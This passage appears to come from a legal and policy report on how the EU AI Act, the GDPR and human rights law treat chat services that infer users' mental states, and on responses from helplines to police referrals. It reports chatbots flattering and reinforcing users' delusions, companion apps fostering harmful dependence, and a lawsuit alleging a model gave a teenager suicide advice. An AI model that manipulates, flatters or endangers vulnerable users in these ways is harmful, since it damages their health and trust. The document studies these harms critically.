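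Users who type are entitled to be told less. Under Article 50(1), a provider must design a chat service so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50(3) does not require the service to tell them that it is also inferring their state of mind from their words. Data protection law may require more information, and the Commission says that giving the notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. There is also an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards.

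### Manipulation through text

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) do not depend on biometric data, so they apply to typed conversations. Many of the European Commission's examples are chatbots. Both provisions restrict what an AI system does to people, so a service may be allowed to infer that a user is desperate but still break the law by how it uses that inference.

Article 5(1)(a) applies if four conditions are all met:

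1. Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to do so, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

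The model in the earlier example covertly steers the man away from his belief about his television, and the Commission regards interference with the formation of beliefs as a way of impairing decisions. A claim under Article 5(1)(a) may still fail because the man is not harmed. The Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, covert steering that left the man better off would not breach Article 5(1)(a).

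Shaheed's approach to freedom of thought is stricter, because damaging a person's rational decision-making may violate that freedom even if the outcome is good. A public hospital that ran such a chatbot could therefore comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still violate the man's freedom of thought.

Harm is easier to show when a model strengthens a delusion. Suppose a case like Allan Brooks's arose in the EU, and a user gave up a job because a chat model had spent weeks confirming a false belief. Lack of intent alone would not exempt the company from the ban on manipulation. The Commission recognises that a model can learn to manipulate people from its training data, or from training that rewards it for replies people like. But the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. The Commission is similarly lenient about false statements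 that a model makes by accident, if the company has warned users and built in safeguards.

Such a case would therefore depend largely on whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to reduce the risk. Transluce's finding that even the newest models sometimes reinforced delusions would help show that the harm was foreseeable. The provider could cite improvements in its models, long-conversation tests and crisis referrals as evidence of reasonable precautions.

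### Exploiting vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it does not require proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

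The teenager qualifies by being under 18. The man may qualify if he has a long-term mental impairment, since the European Commission counts such impairments as disabilities. The student probably does not qualify. A short period of despair is not a disability, and the Commission excludes loneliness and grievances from "specific social or economic situation" because anybody may experience them. She would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which can cover the exploitation of other weaknesses.

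A service that infers that the man is psychotic and suggests that he see a doctor is helping him, not exploiting his vulnerability. A service that uses the inference to sell him an expensive and useless treatment is close to the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that persuades people with mental disabilities to buy costly medical products. It would probably break the law if the financial or psychological harm was significant.

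Answering the teenager's questions about the manifesto does not exploit the teenager's age. The Commission describes a chatbot that exploits migrants' social situation by detecting their discontent and pushing them towards extremist views, including violence. A service that did the same to a lonely 15-year-old would be exploiting the teenager's age, and the Commission accepts a lower threshold of harm for children.

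Companion apps are another likely target. The Commission is concerned about systems that imitate human emotions so convincingly that children form unhealthy attachments to them, and about apps that make users of any age emotionally dependent and contribute to suicidal behaviour. But it does not object to a companion merely for being appealing and keeping people talking. A reviewer would need evidence that the service encouraged harmful dependence, such as instructions to make users feel guilty when they try to leave.

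These bans also give providers a reason to infer more about their users. A company that must prevent foreseeable harm may decide to look for signs of dependence or delusion in everyone's conversations, and its records may later show what it knew and when. The Commission warns that checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of deployers' activities. That warning does not directly help the student, because someone chatting at home for personal reasons is not a deployer.

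## Applying privacy and data protection law to inferred mental states

Under EU data protection law, the student is a "data subject", the person the data describes, and can enforce her rights directly against the company, although she is not a deployer under the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act "shall not affect" the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a company can comply with the Act and still break the GDPR. Most practical limits on inferring mental states from typed text come from the GDPR and the treaty rights to privacy. These rights are qualified, but they also cover the many inferences whose claim to absolute protection is doubtful.

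### The treaty tests for interfering with privacy

Under Article 8 of the European Convention, the European Court of Human Rights first asks whether a state has interfered with somebody's private life or correspondence. This is usually easy to show. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), about the fingerprints and DNA of two people whom no court had convicted, it held that merely storing data about private life is an interference, whether or not anybody uses the data later. The government must then pass the tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality:

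1. A law must provide for the interference, clearly enough for people to foresee its use and with safeguards against abuse.
2. The interference must pursue an aim listed in Article 8(2), such as protecting health or preventing crime.
3. It must answer a pressing social need, and the government must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it.
4. The benefit must justify the intrusion, given the safeguards and any gentler alternatives.

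In the earlier example, a government orders every chat service to screen for suicide risk. An order to "monitor users for distress" would probably fail the first test because nobody could tell what it covers. A precise order would easily pass the first two tests, and the dispute would then be about whether a permanent helpline link would work as well and how much error is acceptable. In the earlier illustration, about 88% of the less precise suicide detector's flags were wrong. A court might accept that error rate for a banner the student can dismiss, but would be unlikely to accept it for a list of names sent to a health authority.

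*Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) is the closest precedent for the teenager's case. The police had kept records of an elderly peace campaigner's attendance at demonstrations, although he had no criminal convictions. The Court accepted that the police had reason to collect the data but found that keeping it violated Article 8, partly because the data revealed his political opinions and the safeguards were too weak. A state that kept a "possible sympathiser" flag after ruling out any danger from the teenager would have the same problem.

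Article 17 of the ICCPR forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and lists no permitted aims. The UN Human Rights Committee said in General Comment No. 16 (1988) that an interference can be arbitrary even if a law provides for it, and in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) it required interference to be proportionate and necessary. So the two treaties apply similar tests in practice. General Comment No. 16 also states that people should be able to find out which public and private bodies hold data about them and to have mistakes corrected. The GDPR makes both rights enforceable against companies.

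### Whether an inferred flag is personal data

The GDPR applies to American companies that offer chat services to people in the EU. It covers any information relating to a person who is or can be identified, including by an account number or other online identifier. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examination script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments. A flag marking the student as a suicide risk is an assessment of her, so it is personal data even if no human has read it.

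*Nowak* is a better comparison for a risk flag than *YS and Others* (2014), which a company might cite. In *YS*, the Court decided that the legal analysis in a Dutch immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data. That analysis was about how the law applied to the applicant's circumstances, whereas a risk flag is a conclusion about the student herself.

The GDPR applies even if the company does not store the flag. "Processing" means any operation on personal data, including calculating a score that the service discards as soon as it has chosen a model. However, the student would find it hard to prove that such a score existed, and an access request would not recover it.

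### Health, religion and political opinion

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health and data that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. Three rulings establish that an inference can fall into these categories.

*OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations, including their partners' names, appeared online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the Court treated publishing the name as processing special category data because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

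In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), the Court of Justice (CJEU 2023) applied the same approach to Facebook's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. The prohibition applied if the data could reveal information about, for example, a person's health, whether that person was the user or somebody else. A user who tells a chat model about her brother's psychosis has therefore supplied health data about him.

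The third ruling, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), is the most useful for chat services. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued. The CJEU (2024) held that the orders were health data because a seller could deduce something about a customer's health from them. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer. The Court added that the prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it.

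A company therefore cannot defend a suicide detector by arguing that it is too unreliable to produce health data. A flag that wrongly marks the student as suicidal when she only wants a holiday is still health data about her. So is the flag on the novelist who triggers a crisis banner, if the company records it as a suicide risk. A note that the man may be psychotic is also health data. A note that the teenager admires the attacker's cause reveals a political opinion, or perhaps a religious belief. If a classifier labelled a believer's account of prayer as a hallucination, the result would fall into two special categories, health and religious belief.

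The list in Article 9 does not include emotions or intentions in themselves. "The user is annoyed" is ordinary personal data, and "the user is in despair" is health data only if it allows a conclusion about her mental health, which it often will. A mere intention to attack somebody is not on the list either, although Article 10 restricts data about criminal offences.

A broad reading of "sensitive data" could cover almost every conversation, because people mention headaches, churches and elections all the time. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. On a strict reading, OpenAI would need an Article 9 exception before ChatGPT could answer a question about a headache. The Court avoided a similar result in *GC and Others* (2019), where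 it accepted that a search engine cannot check every page for sensitive data in advance and applied the prohibition within the limits of the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A chat company could use this argument to defend the model that writes the replies, but it would be much less convincing for a separate classifier built to find suicidal people.

### The search for an exception

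A company that processes special category data needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9, as Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* points out. Article 6 is easier to satisfy. The company would probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing harm. Under the CJEU's *Meta Platforms* judgment, it would then have to tell users what the interest is, process only the data strictly necessary for it, and show that users' rights do not outweigh it. A court would also ask whether a less intrusive method would work as well. A legal obligation can be a lawful basis too, but only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so California's referral duty would not be a lawful basis for screening a student in Dublin.

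The obvious exception under Article 9 is explicit consent. It suits a feature that people choose to turn on, such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact, because the company can explain exactly what it will infer and who will learn of it. It is poorly suited to universal screening, because consent must be freely given, and a person who must agree to suicide screening or lose a service she needs for her degree may not have much choice. The Court held in *Meta Platforms* that users can validly consent to processing by a dominant company, but that dominance counts against the consent and the company must prove it was freely given. Users may also withdraw consent at any time, and those who are hiding a plan have the most reason to do so. The student also cannot consent for the friend whose overdose she describes.

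Article 9's exception for vital interests, such as saving somebody's life, applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. The student can read a question and answer it, so she does not meet that condition. Somebody who has lost consciousness after an overdose does, and the man might lack legal capacity if his illness were severe enough. The exception can therefore cover an emergency call, but it is a poor basis for reading everyone's messages to find out who might need one. In *Meta Platforms* the Court refused to let a commercial social network rely on protecting life in a purely abstract and preventive way. It was interpreting Article 6, which does not require the person to be incapable of consenting, so Article 9 should be harder to satisfy. OpenAI could correctly argue that a suicide detector is far more closely connected to saving lives than Facebook's data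 collection was, but Article 9 would still require the person to be incapable of consenting.

The exception for substantial public interest is the best fit in principle, because it does not depend on each user's consent. But it requires a proportionate EU or national law with suitable safeguards, and the EU has no general law authorising chat companies to screen their users for suicide risk. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, offers a model. Its Data Protection Act 2018 permits some processing to protect children, and adults at risk, when asking for consent would undermine the protection. An adult counts as "at risk" only if she has care or support needs that leave her unable to protect herself, so a company could rely on the law more easily for a 15-year-old than for the student. If an EU country passed a broader law, the state might become responsible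 for the inference, and users could then invoke freedom of thought against it.

The health care exception covers diagnosis and treatment under the law or a contract with a health professional, and a person with a duty of secrecy must be responsible for the data. A hospital's own chatbot could qualify. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists when it designed its safety features, but they are not treating the student, and she did not use ChatGPT as a patient.

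Two further exceptions are of little help. One covers data that a user has "manifestly" made public, which requires a deliberate choice to make it accessible to everybody. Typing into a private chat does not meet that requirement. The other allows a company to process sensitive data to defend a legal claim. This can justify keeping one conversation after a dispute has arisen, but not screening a billion people in case one of them sues.

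Universal screening by a consumer chat service therefore has no clear basis in Article 9. A regulator may be reluctant to say so, since the remedy could be to switch off a system that sometimes saves lives. It would be more likely to make the service limit its processing by not storing flags when temporary ones are enough, getting separate consent for notes it keeps, and meeting a short deadline for deletion.

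### Automated decisions after *SCHUFA*

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A helpline banner does not have such effects, and an unannounced change of model probably does not either. Closing an account that someone needs for work might, and so might a report to the police.

Companies usually respond that a person makes the final decision. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) weakens that defence. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a chat company's automated flag may itself be a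 decision if the company's reviewer confirms nearly every flag.

A Dutch case illustrates what real human review requires. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, because it had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A chat company should therefore record how often its reviewers overrule the classifier, what information they see, and whether users can explain themselves before the company closes their accounts. In an emergency there may be no time to hear users first, but the company could still hear them afterwards.

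Article 22(4) permits automated decisions based on health data or political opinions only with explicit consent or under a law on substantial public interest, so the company again needs one of the two exceptions it found difficult to use. The GDPR's explanatory recitals add that such decisions should not concern children, which is a further problem if the company wants to ban or report the teenager based on a score.

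### A stored note, from creation to access request

Suppose the student is an adult in Dublin who tells ChatGPT that she wants to disappear. A model then writes a safety summary, one of the stored notes described earlier, which might read: "User says she wants to disappear. Possible suicidal intent." The note's first sentence repeats what she said, and the second is an inference about her health.

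Because the company processes health data on a large scale, it must assess the risks to users' rights before Monday and record how it will reduce them (Article 35). It must also tell users why it makes such notes, on what legal basis, who receives them, and either how long it keeps them or how it decides. A privacy notice that only repeated OpenAI's phrase "only for a limited time" would probably not meet that last requirement. OpenAI says clinicians advised it on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it, so OpenAI presumably has criteria it could publish.

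On Thursday she asks in a new chat how many sleeping pills are safe to take. ChatGPT reads the note and declines to give a number. OpenAI wrote the note for this use, so it raises no new issue of purpose, but using the note to set her insurance premium or choose her advertisements would raise one. OpenAI has also said it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks. It could not simply reuse the existing notes for that work, because the GDPR restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

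She suspects that something has changed and sends an access request under Article 15. The company normally has a month to reply and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. She does not have to explain why she is asking. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The reply should include the text of the note, its purpose, how long the company will keep it and who has received it. A download of her chat history would not be a complete answer, because it would leave out the note.

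The company might refuse, arguing that the note would reveal how its detector works. Article 15 gives trade secrets some protection, but a company cannot use them to withhold everything. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. It also held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The company's argument is weak here because a two-sentence note reveals very little about a classifier.

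If the company deletes such notes after three weeks but takes four to answer requests, the note may be gone before she sees it. She should therefore ask the company to preserve the note when she makes her request. Article 18 allows this if she needs the note for a legal claim.

When she reads the note, she asks for a correction under Article 16. The company can answer that the note is accurate, since she did write those words and suicidal intent was possible. It also has a good reason not to delete the inference on her denial alone, because people who plan to kill themselves may deny it too. But she has a right to have an incomplete record completed, so the company could add that she says she meant a holiday, and the next model to read the note would then have her explanation too.

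Erasure under Article 17 would give her a stronger remedy. She can demand it if the note is no longer necessary, if she withdraws the consent it depended on, or if the processing was unlawful from the start. If the company had no valid exception under Article 9 when it created the note, the last ground applies and the company must generally erase the note, however careful and accurate it was.

### What regulators have done about chatbots

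In the most relevant decision, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no effective system for keeping children out. Luka had promoted Replika as a way to improve users' mood, so these failures affected a service that invited people to discuss their feelings. But the Garante did not have to decide whether a company may flag such users as suicidal.

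In February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published tests of nine chatbot apps for friendship and mental health, and criticised the apps for rarely or never referring users in crisis to professional help. The regulator was asking for responses that usually depend on detecting a crisis, but the GDPR makes such detection difficult to justify. A model can satisfy both the regulator and the GDPR if it responds to what the user has said and keeps no separate record.

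In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they use information from conversations. The commission used the orders to gather evidence for a study, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Users in the EU can file a complaint with a regulator or go to court, and serious breaches of the GDPR carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU held that national law may also let competitors sue over GDPR violations as unfair commercial practices. A European chat company that had paid for a lawful consent system could ask a German court to stop a rival from screening users without one.

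### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a second set of amendments in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that the EU has already adopted. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the institutions will negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The existing GDPR therefore still applies.

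Four of the proposed changes could affect inferred mental states. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have removed some flags stored under a pseudonym from the GDPR's scope. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected this.

A second change concerns the use of personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group Max Schrems founded, warns that the governments' text would treat processing "in the context of AI" as automatically serving an overriding legitimate interest. Rudl calls this basis legally shaky but notes that users would keep a right to object. Even if noyb is right, a legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6, and a suicide flag would still need an exception under Article 9. The governments' new rules on sensitive data in AI training may matter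 more for such flags, because they could let a company train future detectors on conversations like the student's.

The Commission also proposed letting companies resist access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposals to past workplace cases and found that workers would find it harder to get evidence from their employers. Likewise, if the student wanted the note to sue, the company could call her request an abuse, whereas under *FT v DW* her reason is irrelevant.

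The fourth proposal would make it easier to call an automated decision necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the decision. The change matters most for account bans that do not rely on health data. According to the study that Turki describes, it would have strengthened Uber's case against the drivers whose accounts it deactivated.

### Whether neural data laws reach typed text

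Several governments have passed laws to protect the mind from devices that read the brain. Most of these laws protect only data collected by measuring the nervous system, so they do not cover mental states inferred from what a person types.

| Law | What it protects | Does it reach an inference from typed text? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, constitutional amendment (2021) | Brain activity and information that comes from it | Probably not |
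| Colorado, privacy law as amended in 2024 | Measurements of the nervous system, if used to identify people | No |
| California, privacy law as amended by SB 1223 (in effect since 2025) | Measurements of the nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data | Not as neural data |
| Montana, SB 163 (in effect since October 2025) | Neurotechnology data, but not physical effects of nerve activity such as movement | No |
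| Connecticut, SB 1295 (in effect since July 2026) | Measurements of the central nervous system | Not as neural data |
| Washington, My Health My Data Act (2023) | Health information, including what software infers from other data | Yes, if the inference concerns health |

California's exclusion is the clearest. Software's conclusion that the student was depressed would be neural data if it came from a headset's measurements of her brain activity, but not if it came from her essay. Her privacy interest in the conclusion seems much the same either way.

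The general privacy laws in these states protect her more. California's counts an inference as personal information if a company draws it to build a profile of a person's psychological trends, predispositions or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may ask to see such inferences, even those a company generated itself. Washington's law goes further for health. It covers health information that is derived from non-health data by machine learning, requires consent unless the processing is necessary for a service the consumer requested, and lets consumers sue. In effect, it treats an inferred illness much as the Court of Justice does.

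UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It extends some of its protections to data from outside the brain, such as eye movements, because such data can also reveal mental states. The same reasoning would support protecting inferences from text, but the Recommendation is about neurotechnology, and a keyboard is not a neurotechnology in any ordinary sense. A user who wants to challenge a note about her state of mind would do better to cite *Lindenapotheke*.

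## Responding to signs of suicide risk, psychosis or mania

When a chat service infers that the student may be suicidal, it can soften its tone, show her a helpline number, alert someone she knows or call the police. A more intrusive response requires more confidence in the inference, because a mistake harms her more and she has less chance to correct it. The table lists the main responses from least to most intrusive.

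| Response | What the service has to infer | Likeliest legal objection |
|---|---|---|
| A changed tone | She may be upset | Alteration of thought, if the tone covertly steers her |
| A direct question | Her remark is ambiguous | Forced disclosure, if she has to answer |
| A helpline number | She may have suicidal thoughts | Data protection, if the service stores the flag |
| Refusal of dangerous details | Nothing, if the rule covers everyone; otherwise, that she may use the details to hurt herself | Punishment, if the service also withholds unrelated help |
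| A break or an ended chat | A long session, or a danger in going on | Punishment, if she depends on the service |
| Human review | A risk serious enough for a stranger to read her messages | Privacy |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | A serious current risk, and a recipient who will help | Privacy and lack of consent |
| Emergency services | Immediate danger that nobody else can deal with in time | Privacy, liberty and the rules on automated decisions |

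### Responses within the conversation

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to acknowledge the feelings of users who want to hurt themselves and to steer them towards help. Weak evidence of risk is enough to justify a warmer tone, because the tone does no harm to a user who is not at risk, such as a student who only wants a holiday.

OpenAI's example of possible mania is a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes they can drive around the clock. In August 2025 the company admitted that ChatGPT might treat this as playful and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. It planned to make the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. The model can give that reply without diagnosing the user, because driving after two sleepless nights is dangerous whether or not the driver is manic. A service can often respond to a danger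 the user describes without inferring an illness.

If a remark is ambiguous, the service can ask what it means. A direct question about suicide leaves the student free to decide what to disclose, as long as the service does not penalise silence. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide. This is good evidence against the worry that asking plants the idea, but it is weaker evidence when a chat model asks, because the studies predate today's models.

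ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to an online directory elsewhere. In 2024 Character.AI, a companion service, introduced a pop-up that shows a crisis line when users type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. The benefit of such prompts is less clear. In a randomised trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), a classifier identified users of an online support platform who seemed to be in crisis. Some received a list of crisis services. Others also answered a question about what might stop them from using one, and received a reply addressing their answer. A few hours later, the second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The trial suggests that services can do better than offer a bare phone number, but it relied on users' own reports and did not measure suicide attempts.

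OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and Google's policy guidelines for Gemini also rule them out. These rules apply to everyone, so the models can follow them without inferring anything about the person asking. There is good evidence that limiting access to dangerous means saves lives. In 1998 Britain restricted the size of paracetamol packets, a limit that didn't require pharmacists to judge customers' states of mind. Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that over about 11 years, England and Wales had 43% fewer suicides by paracetamol than the earlier trend predicted. Refusing information is a weaker barrier than a smaller packet, because a user can look elsewhere.

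Refusing a request because of earlier messages is riskier. If the student in the earlier example asked about sleeping pills only to avoid taking too many, ChatGPT made her less safe by refusing to give a number. It could instead give the dose on the label, warn her about exceeding it and ask how she is.

A chat service only has to track time to remind users to take a break after a very long session. Ending the chat is riskier, because it may cut off the only place where a suicidal person is talking. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes ended chats and temporary suspensions only for concerns about violence or harm to others. When Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it instructed them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. Both policies seem right. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s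 in November 2025, which restricts far more users but requires inferring age rather than state of mind.

### Human review and chosen contacts

The student's conversation is no longer private once a stranger reads it, but with Trusted Contact she would at least be warned. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature sends a conversation to reviewers only after ChatGPT has told the user that an alert is possible. This removes much of the concealment that troubled users about OpenAI's router, but OpenAI describes no way for her to explain herself to the reviewers before they send the alert.

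The alert reveals little, and it warns the contact that the system may have misread the student. She chooses the contact, who has a week to accept, and either of them can end the arrangement. This makes Trusted Contact the easiest of the outside alerts to defend. But it covers only suicide, not psychosis or mania, and OpenAI offers it only to adults with personal accounts. The student cannot enrol with an account that her university provides through ChatGPT Edu.

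OpenAI tells contacts that it processes their details under its legitimate interests or, in exceptional cases, someone's vital interests. Those grounds may well cover a friend's email address. But the alert also reveals health data about the student, so OpenAI would need her explicit consent when she enrols.

Few people may know the feature exists. A producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) set up a new account and saw no mention of it, and the voice version of ChatGPT at first responded that it did not have the feature. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

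People in crisis may also be the least likely to enrol. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. But people in peer support groups run by psychologist Ursula Whiteside's organisation liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. OpenAI could reach more people by enrolling everyone automatically, but would lose the consent that makes the feature lawful. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested offering the feature to all users before any emergency, which would preserve consent and not require inferring anyone's mental state.

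### Emergency services

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In its fullest account of its referrals, published in April 2026, OpenAI reserves them for cases of danger to other people. For self-harm, it describes crisis resources and, for teenagers with linked accounts, notices to parents.

The policy for teenagers is less clear. When OpenAI published *Introducing parental controls*, it was still working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes a firmer promise to contact the authorities in that situation. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that the controls already enabled the police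 to receive notifications, which does not match OpenAI's announcement. The current help page tells parents to call emergency services themselves and does not mention OpenAI calling. A reviewer should ask OpenAI what rule it applies now.

An emergency call also involves the state, whatever the company's legal position. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that, except in emergencies, a state may detain someone as mentally ill only if objective medical evidence reliably shows a disorder serious enough to justify it. Police might rely on a classifier's score to check on the student, but the score is not medical evidence, and a hospital that wanted to keep her would need a doctor's assessment.

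### The case for acting

The right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention sometimes obliges a state to intervene. The test comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded him and killed his father. The authorities violate Article 2 if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and fail to take reasonable measures within their powers. The Court found no violation of Article 2 in that case. In *Keenan v. the United Kingdom* (2001), it applied the test to a prisoner's suicide.

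Britain's Supreme Court extended the duty to a voluntary patient in *Rabone v. Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012). Melanie Rabone, aged 24, killed herself after a hospital let her go home for a weekend. Experts put the risk of suicide at about 5% on the day she left and 10% the next day, and the judges considered that real enough for the duty to apply. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), the European Court's Grand Chamber also accepted that the duty covers voluntary patients, but found that a Portuguese hospital had not breached it when a patient walked out and stepped in front of a train. The Court explained that hospitals have to reduce opportunities for self-harm without infringing patients' autonomy. It found a separate violation because the Portuguese courts took too long over his mother's claim.

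The 5% in *Rabone* was the chance that a patient whom doctors knew well would die within a day or so. It can't be compared directly with the share of a suicide detector's flags that are right, about 12% in the earlier illustration, because a flag counts as right if the stranger is at risk at all. A typical flag therefore indicates a risk well short of the one in *Rabone*, although a message naming a method and a time might not.

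The duty binds states, and courts have mostly applied it where the state controlled the person or was responsible for their care. A public hospital that gives its patients a chatbot would probably meet that condition. A public university might argue that it doesn't, but if its software flagged a student's explicit suicide plan and nobody read the flag, the university would struggle to deny that it should have known about the risk.

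The right to life does not override an absolute right either. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court found that police violated the ban on inhuman treatment by threatening a suspect with pain, even though they hoped to find a kidnapped boy alive. *Osman* itself requires the police to respect the limits other rights place on their powers. A government can therefore cite the right to life to justify intruding on the student's privacy, but not forcing her to reveal a thought.

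Lawsuits give companies a more immediate reason to act. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him specific advice on how to kill himself. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, in which case the repeated referrals did not work and OpenAI's systems had recorded plenty of evidence of that.

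The earlier case of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle. The settlement left open how much a company must do when it detects a suicidal user.

Other cases involve delusions. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs. His mother's estate later sued OpenAI. Allan Brooks, whose transcripts Adler analysed, is also suing. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers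 planned to file more.

Many of these claims concern what the model wrote. A company can have its model refuse to supply a method of suicide, or to confirm that a user's mother is poisoning him, based on the user's words alone. Only the claim that the company should have alerted somebody requires it to assess the user's mental state and report it to someone else. The lawsuits are therefore a strong argument for better replies and a weaker one for more referrals. They may also create bad incentives. A flag that nobody acted on is useful evidence for a plaintiff, so a cautious company could send more alerts or keep fewer records.

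### The case against intrusive responses

Most flags for a rare danger may be wrong, and a police visit can seriously harm someone flagged by mistake. In 2020 the boyfriend of Mona Wang, a nursing student in British Columbia, asked the police to check on her because he feared for her safety. Security cameras filmed an officer dragging her along a corridor and pressing a foot on her head. The officer later pleaded guilty to assault. In the United States, *The Washington Post* found signs of mental illness in roughly a fifth of the people whom police shot dead. These examples don't measure the risk of an ordinary welfare check, and many checks end safely, but a company that requests one cannot control how the officers behave.

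Alerts may also stop people from confiding. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later killed herself. Axios notes that ChatGPT neither encouraged her to do so nor reported the danger, and claims that a human therapist would have had to report it. (Therapists' duties vary, and many clinicians first try to agree a safety plan with the patient.)

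Her case supports both sides. An alert might have brought in her family while there was time. But she told her therapist nothing, and she might have told nobody if she had expected ChatGPT to report her. Blanchard and Farber (2020) studied 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% cited fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation. No comparable study establishes how many chat users would hide such thoughts because of an alert, so a company that introduces one should measure whether disclosures fall.

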